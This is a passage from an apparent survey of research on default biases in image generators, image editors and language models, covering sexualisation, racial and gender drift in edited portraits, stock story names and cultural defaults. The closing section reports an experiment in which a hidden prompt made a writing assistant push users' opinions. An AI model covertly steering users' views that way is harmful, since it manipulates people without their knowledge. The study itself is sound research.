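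Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the model sexualises women of colour, particularly Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women. The figures strongly support this for the four Latin American countries in the table, including Mexico, but not for women of colour in general. India scored only slightly above the United States, Egypt scored below it, and Ethiopia and Japan had the lowest scores. Ghosh and Caliskan count a picture as unsafe for work if its "sexy" score is higher than its "neutral" score, and only the four Latin American countries meet that standard on average.

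The paper describes the scores as probabilities for five categories, so a picture's scores should add up to 1, yet Colombia's two averages add up to 1.24. The detector may have reacted partly to framing, because most pictures of American and European women were headshots, while those of Latin American women emphasised their breasts and hips. On the other hand, Stable Diffusion's own filter blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru, so the true scores for those countries were probably higher.

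Japan ranks at the bottom here but at the top in Schramowski and colleagues' results. One likely reason is the difference in prompts, since "body" draws attention to the body and "front-facing photo" to the face. Another is that the developers of version 2.1 filtered out images they considered unsafe before training. A ranking of nationalities from one prompt and model version may therefore not hold for another.

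#### The same prompts in four models

Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, studied the stereotype of perceiving Black girls as older and more sexual than White girls of the same age. They asked four image models for pictures of Black and White girls aged 10, 14 and 18 in dresses. Human annotators rated how revealing each outfit was from 1 to 5.

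| Model | Average rating for Black girls minus White girls, across the three ages |
|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Meta's image model | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.16 to 0.17 |

Playground's differences were statistically clear at every age. Meta's were small, and clear only for the youngest group. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no reliable difference, which is good evidence that image models need not have this bias.

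Stable Diffusion and FLUX treated the two groups alike, but for the two older ages they produced more revealing outfits overall for both groups than the other two models did. The prompts described every girl as "attractive", "beautiful" or "seductive". Using "seductive" is a request for sexual emphasis, so the results do not purely reflect the models' defaults. The image test did not include boys, so it cannot show whether the models treat girls differently from boys.

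#### A result that may be backwards

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the claim that models sexualise women by default. The researchers generated full-length pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, whose developers say they trained it only on safe-for-work images. The prompts described men, women and non-binary people with positive, negative or neutral traits, such as "a woman with narrow lips". Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures, and 22% of the ratings fell in the more sexualised half of a six-point scale. According to the paper, pictures of women described in neutral terms received the lowest ratings for sexual content.

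That conclusion may be reversed. The paper reports a difference of 0.621 between the average ratings of men with positive traits and women with neutral ones, listed in that order. Dinkar and colleagues interpret this as a higher rating for the men. But the tool they name, from the statistical software package statsmodels, subtracts the first group's average from the second's. If the table follows that convention, the women had the higher rating.

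Other results in the paper point to the same mistake. For example, it reports that women described positively looked more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women described neutrally, which surprised the researchers. If the signs were reversed, the positive descriptions would have made the women look less ugly, as one would expect. The finding that unattractive traits lead to more sexualised pictures of women would also reverse. The group averages would show whether the signs are wrong, but until someone checks them, this study is not good evidence in either direction.

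#### Women compared with men

Sexualisation in generated pictures differs more consistently between women and men than among women. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues generated 26,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium from prompts such as "front photo of a happy Black woman". Some prompts had no adjective like "happy". In both versions, women had bare necks and shoulders or visible cleavage more often than men did, whatever the adjective. An automatic detector also flagged pictures of women as unsafe for work more often than pictures of men.

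The detector is the weaker part of this evidence. Doh and colleagues warn that such detectors tend to flag women more readily, so a woman and a man showing the same amount of skin might get different scores. The same problem could have inflated the difference between women and men in Ghosh and Caliskan's study. The researchers also inspected the pictures without a detector, but this inspection was qualitative and did not measure how often sexualisation occurred. Women's everyday clothes also often have lower necklines than men's, so some of the difference may reflect ordinary dress rather than sexualisation.

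Training-data captions may explain the results on Latin American women. Doh and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. Later stages can add to such associations, since some reward models give higher scores to pictures with more exposed skin, especially for women. Stable Diffusion 3.5's developers filtered more extensively than their predecessors, including with classifiers for sexual content, but the difference in exposure between women and men remained.

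## Unrequested changes to race, skin tone and gender

**Identity drift** is an unrequested change in a depicted person's apparent race, skin tone, gender, age or features. It can occur when an image-to-image editor redraws a face that the user wanted to keep.

Drift in race, skin tone or gender is easier to judge when a model edits a photograph than bias is when it generates pictures from text alone, because the photograph shows what the person looks like. Many different people could fit the prompt "a CEO at a desk", so only the pattern across many pictures can show a bias. But if a Black woman uploads her photograph and asks for a business suit, a result that shows a White woman is an error, whatever the proportion of Black women among CEOs.

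The comparison still takes judgement because researchers can assess only how a person looks, not how they identify, and some requests justify a change in appearance. For example, someone who asks to look thirty years older should get wrinkles, and a new setting may change the lighting.

### Rona Wang's headshot

In July 2023, the image tool Playground AI changed the apparent race of Rona Wang, a recent MIT graduate, when she uploaded a selfie and asked for "a professional LinkedIn profile photo". The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional.’* (2023) reports that the result was nearly identical to the selfie, except that Wang, who is Asian American, now had paler skin and blue eyes. Wang (2024), in *Colorless*, adds that the tool lightened her hair and changed the shape of her nose but did not alter the background or give her a blazer, which are the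 changes the request most obviously called for.

Playground AI's founder, Suhail Doshi, replied on Twitter that the models "aren't instructable like that" and would pick something generic based on the prompt. He also said the product couldn't preserve a face while restyling it. His explanation describes the same problem as the complaint, since the model replaced a particular person with a generic one, who in this case was White.

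When the Globe sent him questions, Doshi replied by asking whether a single die roll of 1 shows that the die is biased. He was right that one picture cannot establish a default, and Wang herself said the result might have been a blip. But one picture can show that an edit failed, because her selfie shows what she looks like. It takes many more edits to find out whether such failures tend in a particular direction.

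### Doctors, CEOs and dishwashers

Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*. They took 25 portraits each of White women, White men, Black women and Black men from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection whose subjects reported their own race and gender. The model edited each portrait to show the person in two high-paid jobs (doctor and CEO) and two low-paid ones (dishwasher and fast-food worker). This gave 50 pictures for each group and pay level at each of three edit strengths. CLIP then labelled the person in each picture as a man or a woman.

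| Person in the portrait | New job | Gender changed at strength 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | High-paid | 18% | 48% | 76% |
| Black women | High-paid | 20% | 42% | 72% |
| White men | High-paid | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Black men | High-paid | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| White women | Low-paid | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| Black women | Low-paid | 2% | 16% | 28% |
| White men | Low-paid | 38% | 62% | 56% |
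| Black men | Low-paid | 22% | 42% | 58% |

At the software's standard setting of 0.8, nearly half of the White women edited into doctors or CEOs came out looking like men, while most of the White men edited into dishwashers or fast-food workers came out looking like women. The direction of the change depended on the job. With 50 pictures of 25 people, each percentage could easily be off by ten points, but the differences between jobs are much larger than that.

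At a strength of 1.0, noise hides nearly all of the source portrait, so the model has little to work from except the prompt. The results at that strength therefore mostly show whom the model draws as a doctor or CEO, and are weak evidence of how well it preserves a face that it can still detect. A little information from the portrait probably gets through. For high-paid jobs, 76% of the results were men when the portrait showed a White woman and 92% when it showed a White man, and these shares would be the same if the source had no influence.

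At 0.6, much more of the source remains, and the results for high-paid jobs are harder to interpret. The model changed White men's apparent gender about as often as White women's. Its defaults for doctors and CEOs would not explain changes from men to women, since it drew mostly men for these jobs at 1.0. Some of the changes at 0.6 are therefore probably due to distorted faces or labelling mistakes.

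Saravanan and colleagues repeated the test on portraits that Stable Diffusion had generated itself. At 0.6, the high-paid edits changed gender in at most 4% of cases in every group. At 0.8, they changed it for 24% of the White women and 36% of the Black women, but at most 2% of the men. The difference between women and men at the standard setting appeared with both kinds of portrait, though the rates varied.

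To measure skin tone, the researchers averaged each set of faces into one face and calculated its individual typology angle, a dermatological measure that is higher for lighter skin.

| Person in the portrait | Original | High-paid, 0.6 | High-paid, 0.8 | High-paid, 1.0 | Low-paid, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | −16 | −14 | −7 | 22 | 8 |
| Black men | −18 | −17 | −12 | 18 | 3 |
| White women | 39 | 40 | 35 | 38 | 31 |
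| White men | 42 | 41 | 36 | 41 | 33 |

At 0.8, the high-paid edits made the Black faces 6 to 9 points lighter and the White faces 4 to 6 points darker. At 1.0, the White faces were almost back to their original tone, while the Black faces had become more than 35 points lighter. This suggests that the model's usual doctor or CEO has skin close to that of the White people in the database. Its usual dishwasher or fast-food worker is darker, but the edits for those jobs still lightened the Black faces by 20 points or more.

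The faces from Black portraits stayed darker than those from White portraits even at 1.0, which is another sign that some of the source image survives. Random noise averages out over large areas, so it hides the details of a face before it hides the overall brightness.

### Six models and 228 neutral prompts

In *New Job, New Gender*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested more models with many more prompts, using an automatic test called BiasPainter. They chose 54 photographs, three for each combination of race (White, Black or East Asian), gender (male or female) and age (young, middle-aged or elderly). Their 228 prompts named 62 professions, 70 personality traits, 57 objects and 39 activities, as in "a person who is a lawyer" or "a person with a book". Ten annotators had rated how closely each word related to race, gender or age on a five-point scale, and the researchers removed words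 that averaged above 3.

Each model edited every photograph with every prompt, which produced 12,312 pictures per model. Three of the six models were versions of Stable Diffusion, and the others were Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and InstructPix2Pix. BiasPainter then compared each result with its source:

- Gender score = +1 if a man became a woman, −1 if a woman became a man, and 0 otherwise
- Age score = (new apparent age − old apparent age) / 25
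- Race score = (new skin brightness − old skin brightness) / 20

Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, estimated gender and age. The race score measures only the average brightness of the face, excluding the eyes and mouth. A change of 20 in this score is two-thirds of the average difference between the White and Black people in the source photographs. A word's score is the average over its pictures, so a high score means the word tends to change people in the same direction.

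The gender changes followed familiar stereotypes, with a few surprises, such as "brave".

| Kind of prompt | Words that tended to turn men into women | Words that tended to turn women into men |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | Secretary, nurse, cleaner, receptionist | Entrepreneur, CEO, lawyer, president |
| Personality | Brave, loyal, patient, friendly, sympathetic | Arrogant, selfish, clumsy, grumpy, rude |
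| Activity | Cooking, knitting, washing, sewing | Fighting, thinking, drinking |

Changes in skin tone were less consistent. InstructPix2Pix lightened people most for "designer", "banker" and "CEO" and darkened them most for "bartender", "fisherman" and "taxi driver", which looks like an association between light skin and status. But plumber and traffic warden were among the professions for which DALL-E 2 lightened people most. Stable Diffusion 2.1 darkened people most for "doctor" and "entrepreneur", although in Saravanan and colleagues' test it lightened skin when it turned Black portraits into doctors and CEOs. The choice of photographs may explain some of this, because only a third of BiasPainter's photographs show Black people. A model that moves everyone towards a medium skin tone would therefore darken most of the faces.

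The three Stable Diffusion models had the highest overall bias scores, at about 0.65, followed by Midjourney and DALL-E 2 at 0.55 and InstructPix2Pix at 0.42. Models with similar overall scores could still differ greatly in what they changed. For example, DALL-E 2 changed gender much less than Midjourney but changed age more.

The published scores also don't entirely fit the formulas. Half the photographs show men, so even if "nurse" turned every man into a woman, its average gender score should be 0.5, but its score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 is 1.0. The gender scores listed for the most biased words are all multiples of one-ninth, which suggests each came from nine photographs of one gender. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than the exact scores or the ranking of models.

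Five annotators compared 300 generated images with their source images, and BiasPainter's classifications matched theirs 90.8% of the time. For age and skin tone, the researchers included only pairs with a large change or almost none, so the test left out the hardest cases. The annotators judged whether skin had become lighter or darker, not whether the person's race had changed. The 90.8% figure therefore supports BiasPainter's detection of clear changes in gender, age and skin tone, but not its use of skin brightness to represent race.

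### Newer open-weight editors

All six of those models date from 2022 or 2023. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three newer editors that anyone can download: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They selected 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied 20 prompts to every portrait, which produced 5,040 pictures in total.

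Ten of the prompts described occupations, including CEO, surgeon, cleaner and fashion model. The other ten were about what the researchers call vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair, growing old or receiving free meals. None of the prompts mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each result with its source and scored it from 1 to 5 on several scales. Seo and colleagues used the scores to define two kinds of failure:

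- **Soft erasure** means that the editor returns a picture but largely ignores the request, with a score of 2 or less for edit success. In one example, the prompt asked for a wheelchair user and the picture barely changed.
- **Stereotype replacement** means that the edit also changes the person's apparent race or gender, with a score of 3 or more for either. In one example, a Black woman edited into a CEO got lighter skin and a different hair texture.

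The second name overstates what the scores measure, because a score of 3 means an "ambiguous" change and the scales do not require the change to match a stereotype.

| Editor | Soft erasure | Race changed, all portraits | Indian | Black | Southeast Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 6.2% | 13.4% | 18.5% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 1.3% |
| Step1X-Edit | 21.6% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
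| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.0% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 6.7% | 15.8% | 1.7% |

Across the three editors, race changed in 14% of the results for Indian portraits and 1% for White ones. The rates for Latino, Middle Eastern, Black and Southeast Asian portraits were between 12% and 14%, and the rate for East Asian portraits was about 6%. Each group had only 12 portraits, so the exact order could easily change with different people, but White portraits had by far the lowest rate.

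The two kinds of failure need to be considered together, because an editor that returned every photograph unchanged would never change anyone's race. Step1X-Edit had the lowest overall rate of race change, perhaps partly because it ignored more than a fifth of the requests. Qwen-Image-Edit's rate was only slightly higher, although it carried out nearly all the requests.

Skin tone changed much more often. The judges found lighter skin in 62–71% of the results, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White ones.

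These percentages are probably too high. When the two judges differed by one point, the researchers averaged their scores and rounded the result up. On the skin-tone scale, 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin. A picture therefore counted as lighter if one judge saw no change and the other saw slightly lighter skin, but as unchanged if the other saw slightly darker skin. The judges also knew the race of the person in the source, which may have led them to expect certain changes.

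Human raters provide a useful comparison. Thirty people scored 500 of the pictures, with three ratings for each.

| Editor | Average skin-tone score from model judges | From human raters |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 |

People also saw lightening on average, but only about a third as much as the model judges did. Their scores differed clearly between racial groups, in the same general direction as the judges' scores. On race change, people and model judges gave similar averages. The human ratings therefore support the finding that drift is unequal, but not the claim that most edits visibly lighten skin.

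A supplementary test on gender is much less convincing. Seo and colleagues report that 84% of FLUX's results and 86% of Qwen's matched the gender stereotype for the occupation in the prompt. But most of these prompts included a pronoun that also matched the stereotype, as in "The nurse was properly thanked by the chief because she gave excellent care." An editor that draws a woman for this prompt is using information the user supplied, so the result does not reveal a default.

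### Editors from Google, OpenAI and Adobe

Seo and colleagues warn against applying their results to closed editors, whose weights are not public. There is much less evidence on the current editors from Google, OpenAI and Adobe. BiasPainter included two closed systems, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, but companies have replaced the versions it tested.

More recent tests of Google's and OpenAI's models show a strong default when there is no source photograph. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people from each model appeared White. Most of Gemini's were women, while most of GPT's were men, with lighter skin. An editing model that stopped following the source photograph could drift towards these defaults, but a clear photograph is strong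 evidence of what someone looks like, so the 96% figure is a poor guide to how often an edit would change a person's race.

Informal trials of headshot tools often don't check for unrequested changes to race, skin tone or gender. In a Duke University blog post (2026), the writer gave one photograph to Gemini and ChatGPT. The writer found Gemini's headshot disappointing and ChatGPT's impressive, but did not assess whether either tool had changed the person's skin tone.

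Drift in closed editors can also darken skin. In a video that spread in April 2025, someone repeatedly asked ChatGPT for an exact replica of a picture of a White woman, using each result as the next source. According to the Daily Dot, her skin gradually darkened and her hair changed texture until the picture showed a Black woman who looked nothing like her. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) found that the model performed poorly when an edit had to preserve the original lighting, shading and colour tones exactly, which may help explain the change. If each copy is slightly darker than the last, a small colour error can eventually look like a change of race. A default towards White people cannot explain this video, but one video can't show how often such darkening happens.

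### Lighting, studio style and measurement error

Skin can look lighter in a photograph because the light is brighter. Balestrio cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, a set of ten reference shades. Makeup and colour grading can also change apparent skin tone. In Seo and colleagues' study, an image could therefore be scored "slightly lighter" just because the editor had made the lighting brighter.

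Such measurements can mislead, as Saravanan and colleagues' generated portraits show. Some of their portraits of White men were so badly lit that the average face had a typology angle of only 3, compared with 42 for White men in the real photographs. Editing these portraits into doctors and CEOs at a strength of 1.0 raised the angle by 23 points, slightly more than for the generated portraits of Black men and women. Lightening a badly lit picture of a White man doesn't change his race, so the similar increases for the generated portraits of Black people are weak evidence of a change in race. The real photographs provide better evidence, because the same edits lightened the Black faces in them but not the White ones.

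Brighter lighting could explain much of the skin lightening in Seo and colleagues' portraits of White people, and some of the gap between groups, since very pale skin has little room to get lighter. The researchers checked that the portraits were evenly lit, but did not match the lighting or backgrounds between groups. Changes in facial features are harder to explain by lighting. Brighter light does not turn dark eyes blue, and in one of the study's examples, an Indian man edited into a surgeon got a narrower nose as well as lighter skin.

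Studio style is a broader explanation. A professional portrait usually has flattering light and some retouching, and many people who ask for a headshot want both. Image models also tend to idealise people without being asked. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 text-to-image models with prompts that never mentioned looks. For all 23 models with enough rated pictures, human raters found the faces more attractive than those in photographs of real people. An image-editing model with the same tendency might smooth and brighten everyone's skin.

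This explanation does not rule out racial bias, because a model may have learned a style mostly from pictures of White people, which Wang suggested as a possible cause of her result. Alvero and colleagues also found that automatic attractiveness scores were highest for faces from prompts that specified White people and lowest for those that specified Nigerians. These gaps between Black and White people were larger in generated faces than in real photographs, so they did not come only from bias in the scoring tools. Studio style also does not explain some of Seo and colleagues' results well. Skin became lighter with both occupational and vulnerability prompts, and a vulnerability prompt, such as a request to show someone receiving free meals, does not call for a glamorous portrait.

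Measurement error is most likely to affect the gender results from Saravanan and colleagues. CLIP labelled every unedited portrait correctly, but those people were not dressed for a particular job. CLIP may associate a suit or a doctor's coat with men, and so label a woman as a man when an edit dresses her in one. This is unlikely to account for all the changes, because BiasPainter used a different classifier and its annotators confirmed most of the changes they checked.

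For race, the agreement between human raters and model judges is the best evidence that the drift is real. In an experiment covered in a later section, the model judges also gave much lower race-change scores when the prompt described the person's appearance. They would not have done so if they tended to report race changes regardless of the image.

None of these studies identifies which part of an editor causes the drift. As with PULSE's White version of Obama, the generator may supply features that were common in its training data. Reward models that favour White subjects could also contribute. Seo and colleagues point out that separating such causes would require experiments that vary the training data, the tuning and the generation method.

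## Defaults in text and code completion

Text also has gaps, but no mask marks them. A request for a story about a nurse may not give the nurse's name, gender or country. A half-written post may not yet include an opinion, and a request for a program may not specify the programming language or library. A language model has to fill these gaps when it continues the text.

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) distinguishes two ways of testing what a model fills in. Some prompts name a group, as in "The Black woman works as a", and researchers compare how the completions change with the group. Other prompts leave identity out, so that the model is "free to choose". Only the second kind measures a default for identity, but a prompt that names a group still leaves other details for the model to fill in. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) points out that replacing "daughter" with "son" in a request for a children's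 story changes none of the child's unknown preferences. If stories for daughters differ systematically from stories for sons, the model has filled in those preferences from its associations with gender.

### How a model continues or infills text

Ordinary autocomplete repeats four steps:

1. A program splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
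3. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
4. It adds the token to the text and starts again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

Many tools adjust the probabilities before the third step with a setting called temperature, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which sharpens them as in the earlier guidance example. A low temperature can therefore make a tool almost always choose a name that was only moderately more likely than the others.

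To train a model for infilling, a program cuts training documents into three marked pieces and moves the middle one to the end. In the main experiments of *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, the program did this to half the documents. It cut at random characters, so a gap could begin in the middle of a word. The model was trained to predict all three pieces, followed by an end marker.

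When a user later needs a gap filled, the tool gives the model the text before the gap, the text after it and the marker for the middle. The model then writes until it produces the end marker. If it never does, it has often failed to connect the two sides. An ordinary model estimates P(middle | before), while an infilling model estimates P(middle | before, after), so it has more evidence to weigh against its prior. The researchers trained models of eight sizes with and without the rearranged documents, and found that learning to infill did not make the models worse at ordinary prediction.

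### Early tests with named groups

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, had GPT-2 finish ten sentence openings, such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for". They compared the results for women and men, Black people and White people, and gay people and straight people. They scored the sentences with a new measure called regard, which is how favourably a sentence makes readers see the person. Regard differs from sentiment, which is how positive the wording is. For example, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but low regard.

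After openings about jobs, GPT-2 produced more negative continuations for women, Black people and gay people. After openings about reputation, its continuations were more negative for men than for women, but still more negative for Black people and gay people. A Google model trained on different text showed smaller gaps overall. The program that scored the continuations for regard was trained on only 212 labelled sentences and was right about 80% of the time on a test set of 30, so small differences in its scores mean little.

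In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Sixty-six of the completions contained violent language, compared with about 15% when the opening named Christians. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few memorised headlines. Completions stayed consistently violent even when the researchers extended the opening to say the men had walked into a mosque to worship peacefully.

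The 66% figure may overstate the violence. Abid and colleagues counted keywords, including partial matches, and their list contained "shot" and "ax". A completion in which two men order shots of vodka would count as violent. But they used the same list for every religion, so it cannot easily explain a fourfold difference.

Abid and colleagues also put a positive sentence before the opening, such as "Muslims are hard-working." The six most effective of the 50 adjectives reduced the share of violent completions to 20%. "Calm" made little difference, but "hard-working" and "luxurious" worked well, apparently because they moved the story to another subject. Stories about luxurious Muslims, for example, tended to be about money.

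*Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (Hemmatian and Varshney, 2022) repeated the test on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions and avoid toxic output. The model produced few violent completions and showed only a weak bias. When the prompts used common names associated with each religion instead, violent completions increased and the bias against Muslims became stronger. Names of Muslim celebrities from non-violent fields led to fewer violent completions than ordinary Muslim names. This fits the Bayesian account, because a famous name gives the model specific evidence about the person, so the completion depends less on the stereotype.

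The tuning had evidently weakened the model's response to the word "Muslim" more than the underlying association between Muslims and violence. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023) reached a similar conclusion and found that even the improvement for explicit mentions of religion was much smaller in ChatGPT.

It is unclear how often today's models would complete the sentence violently. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a larger version of the test for six newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. But the numbers in its main results table are labeled "illustrative placeholders", so they are not evidence about any model. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) calls religious bias in language models "significantly understudied".

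### Unstated gender in newer models

Recent evidence on gender is much better. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation. They made the request 75 times for each of 106 occupations and inferred the character's gender from the name. Women typically made up 65% to just over 80% of the characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, but men in only five.

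The models still ranked occupations in a stereotypical order. In all ten models, the ranking from most male to most female was closer to people's ratings of how male each job seemed than to US employment figures. The models had therefore raised the share of women across occupations without much changing which jobs ranked as most male.

GPT-2 XL, a much older model, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. Chen and colleagues suspect that later tuning on example answers and human preferences reversed the default. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training text.

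A better test compares the same model before and after each stage of tuning. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, did this with OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They prompted it for 9,600 short narratives about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender, and used another model to classify each person's gender. The table shows the odds that a person was a woman after each stage, as a multiple of the untuned model's odds. The last column converts this to the percentage of women in a job for which the untuned model would make half the people women.

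| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds of a woman, relative to the untuned model | 95% confidence interval | Women, if the untuned model gave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preference tuning as well | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as well | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Gadhia and colleagues emphasise that the odds rise at every stage, but the intervals overlap so much that only the first increase is clear. Part of that increase may come from the different prompts. The researchers instructed the tuned versions to write a narrative but gave the untuned one, which could not follow instructions, a first-person description to continue.

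Tuning also doesn't fully explain the pattern. Even before tuning, OLMo 3 defaulted to women more often than US employment figures would suggest for nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary check. Occupation affected the choice of gender far more than the stage of training did. Relative to the odds for an artist, the odds of a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

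The study also gives a clear example of a default that does not follow the data. In the collection of example answers, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. A model that copied those proportions would have moved towards men in most of these jobs, not towards women.

The default gender also depends on the kind of story. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that models favoured male characters in children's stories when the prompt specified no character traits. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, cites work by Gillespie in which models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving an ambiguous character any gender. Unlike a photorealistic image model, a language model can easily leave a character's gender unspecified, for instance by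 repeating the character's name.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Names show how narrow a default can become. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a version of OLMo for a story 5,000 times each, with requests as plain as "Write a story."

| Word | Share of the 20,000 stories |
|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 51.2% |
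| Keeper | 48.1% |
| Elias | 26.5% |
| Mara | 16.7% |
| Elara | 13.1% |

At least one of 11 such words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The researchers picked the words for being common in these same stories, and the list includes ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor", which makes the figure less striking. The recurring lighthouse is stronger evidence of a default, and more than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

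These are not the most common names and places in the training text. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, but only 52.7 times in the stories used for tuning, 4 times in the fiction from OLMo's main training data, and 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels. The 3,053 tuning stories that contain at least one of the 11 words make up less than 4% of the total.

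They were more common in the later steps, appearing in 3% of the stories among the example answers, 8% in preference tuning and 11% in reinforcement learning. Human raters' preference for familiar text cannot easily explain why models favor such unusual names. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but have not tested, that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and so towards the few that seem safest.

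A reader of a single story would have no reason to object to the name Elias, but the repetition becomes a problem when many people use the same tool or when invented names appear outside fiction. 404 Media's *the ai ghosts contaminating academic publishing* reports that ChatGPT often calls a software developer Marcus Chen, and that Gemini has favoured Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova. It describes research on *The Ghost Couple*, which found that certain stock names tend to appear together, and found them on the web and in academic publications. A model can freely invent a name for a character in a novel, but a name in an academic paper needs to belong to a real person.

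These habits can be changed. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, the most repetitive models used their favourite names 30 to 75 times in 200 stories. One mitigation reduced the top names to 3 to 13 appearances, although similar-sounding combinations, such as Kaelen Voss, still topped the lists.

### Western items in Arabic sentences

Completions can also fail to match a cultural cue already in the text. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected 628 Arabic prompts from social media posts and removed one item from each, such as a dish, a drink or a person's name. In 250 prompts, the rest of the sentence implied that the missing item was Arab. In one, the writer praises their own Arab cooking and then says what they made that day. The other 378 prompts were neutral.

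The researchers also compiled 20,368 Arab and Western items to put in the gaps. For each prompt, they compared randomly chosen Arab items with Western ones and calculated:

score = share of pairs in which P(Western item | prompt) > P(Arab item | prompt)

A model that always followed the cue in the Arab prompts would score close to 0%, and one that chose at random would score 50%. The models mostly scored between 40% and 65%, about the same as on neutral prompts. The scores on the Arab prompts are better evidence that the models ignored the cue than that they strongly favoured the West, though Naous and colleagues describe the results as a preference for Western items.

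The score also gives every pair the same weight, however unlikely both items are. A model could rank many obscure Western dishes above obscure Arab ones and still write "kabsa" most of the time. The researchers' examples of completions are more direct evidence of what models write. GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, an Arabic-English model, often supplied Western items, and models mentioned alcoholic drinks even when the sentence referred to Islamic prayer. The researchers could not score GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary probabilities.

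Models trained only on Arabic still defaulted to Western content, although most multilingual models scored higher on this bias. To find out why, the researchers trained models that only count short word sequences on six Arabic text collections. Wikipedia produced the most Western results, followed by international news and web pages, and local news and tweets produced the least. Much of Arabic Wikipedia is about Western subjects, so a model can learn Western defaults from text that is entirely in Arabic.

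The models date from early 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may use the cues better. The cues were strong, so these errors are more like the blond hair in the half-covered portrait than the guesses a model makes from a blank wall.

### How suggestions change what people write

Autocomplete offers a default to someone who may have been about to write something else. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. Everyone else had an assistant based on GPT-3, which a hidden prompt instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When these participants paused, the assistant suggested text that they could accept one word at a time.

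Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts. Participants with an assistant expressed its view more often than the control group did. In a later survey, their own opinions had also shifted towards that view. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the suggestions caused both changes.

The experiment shows only what a strongly slanted assistant can do. Under the first version of the hidden prompt, the model began to agree with participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before each participant's latest sentence. Without such an instruction, the model uses a half-written opinion as evidence of the writer's view, so an ordinary assistant should have the most influence at the start of a text or on a writer who has not yet taken a side.

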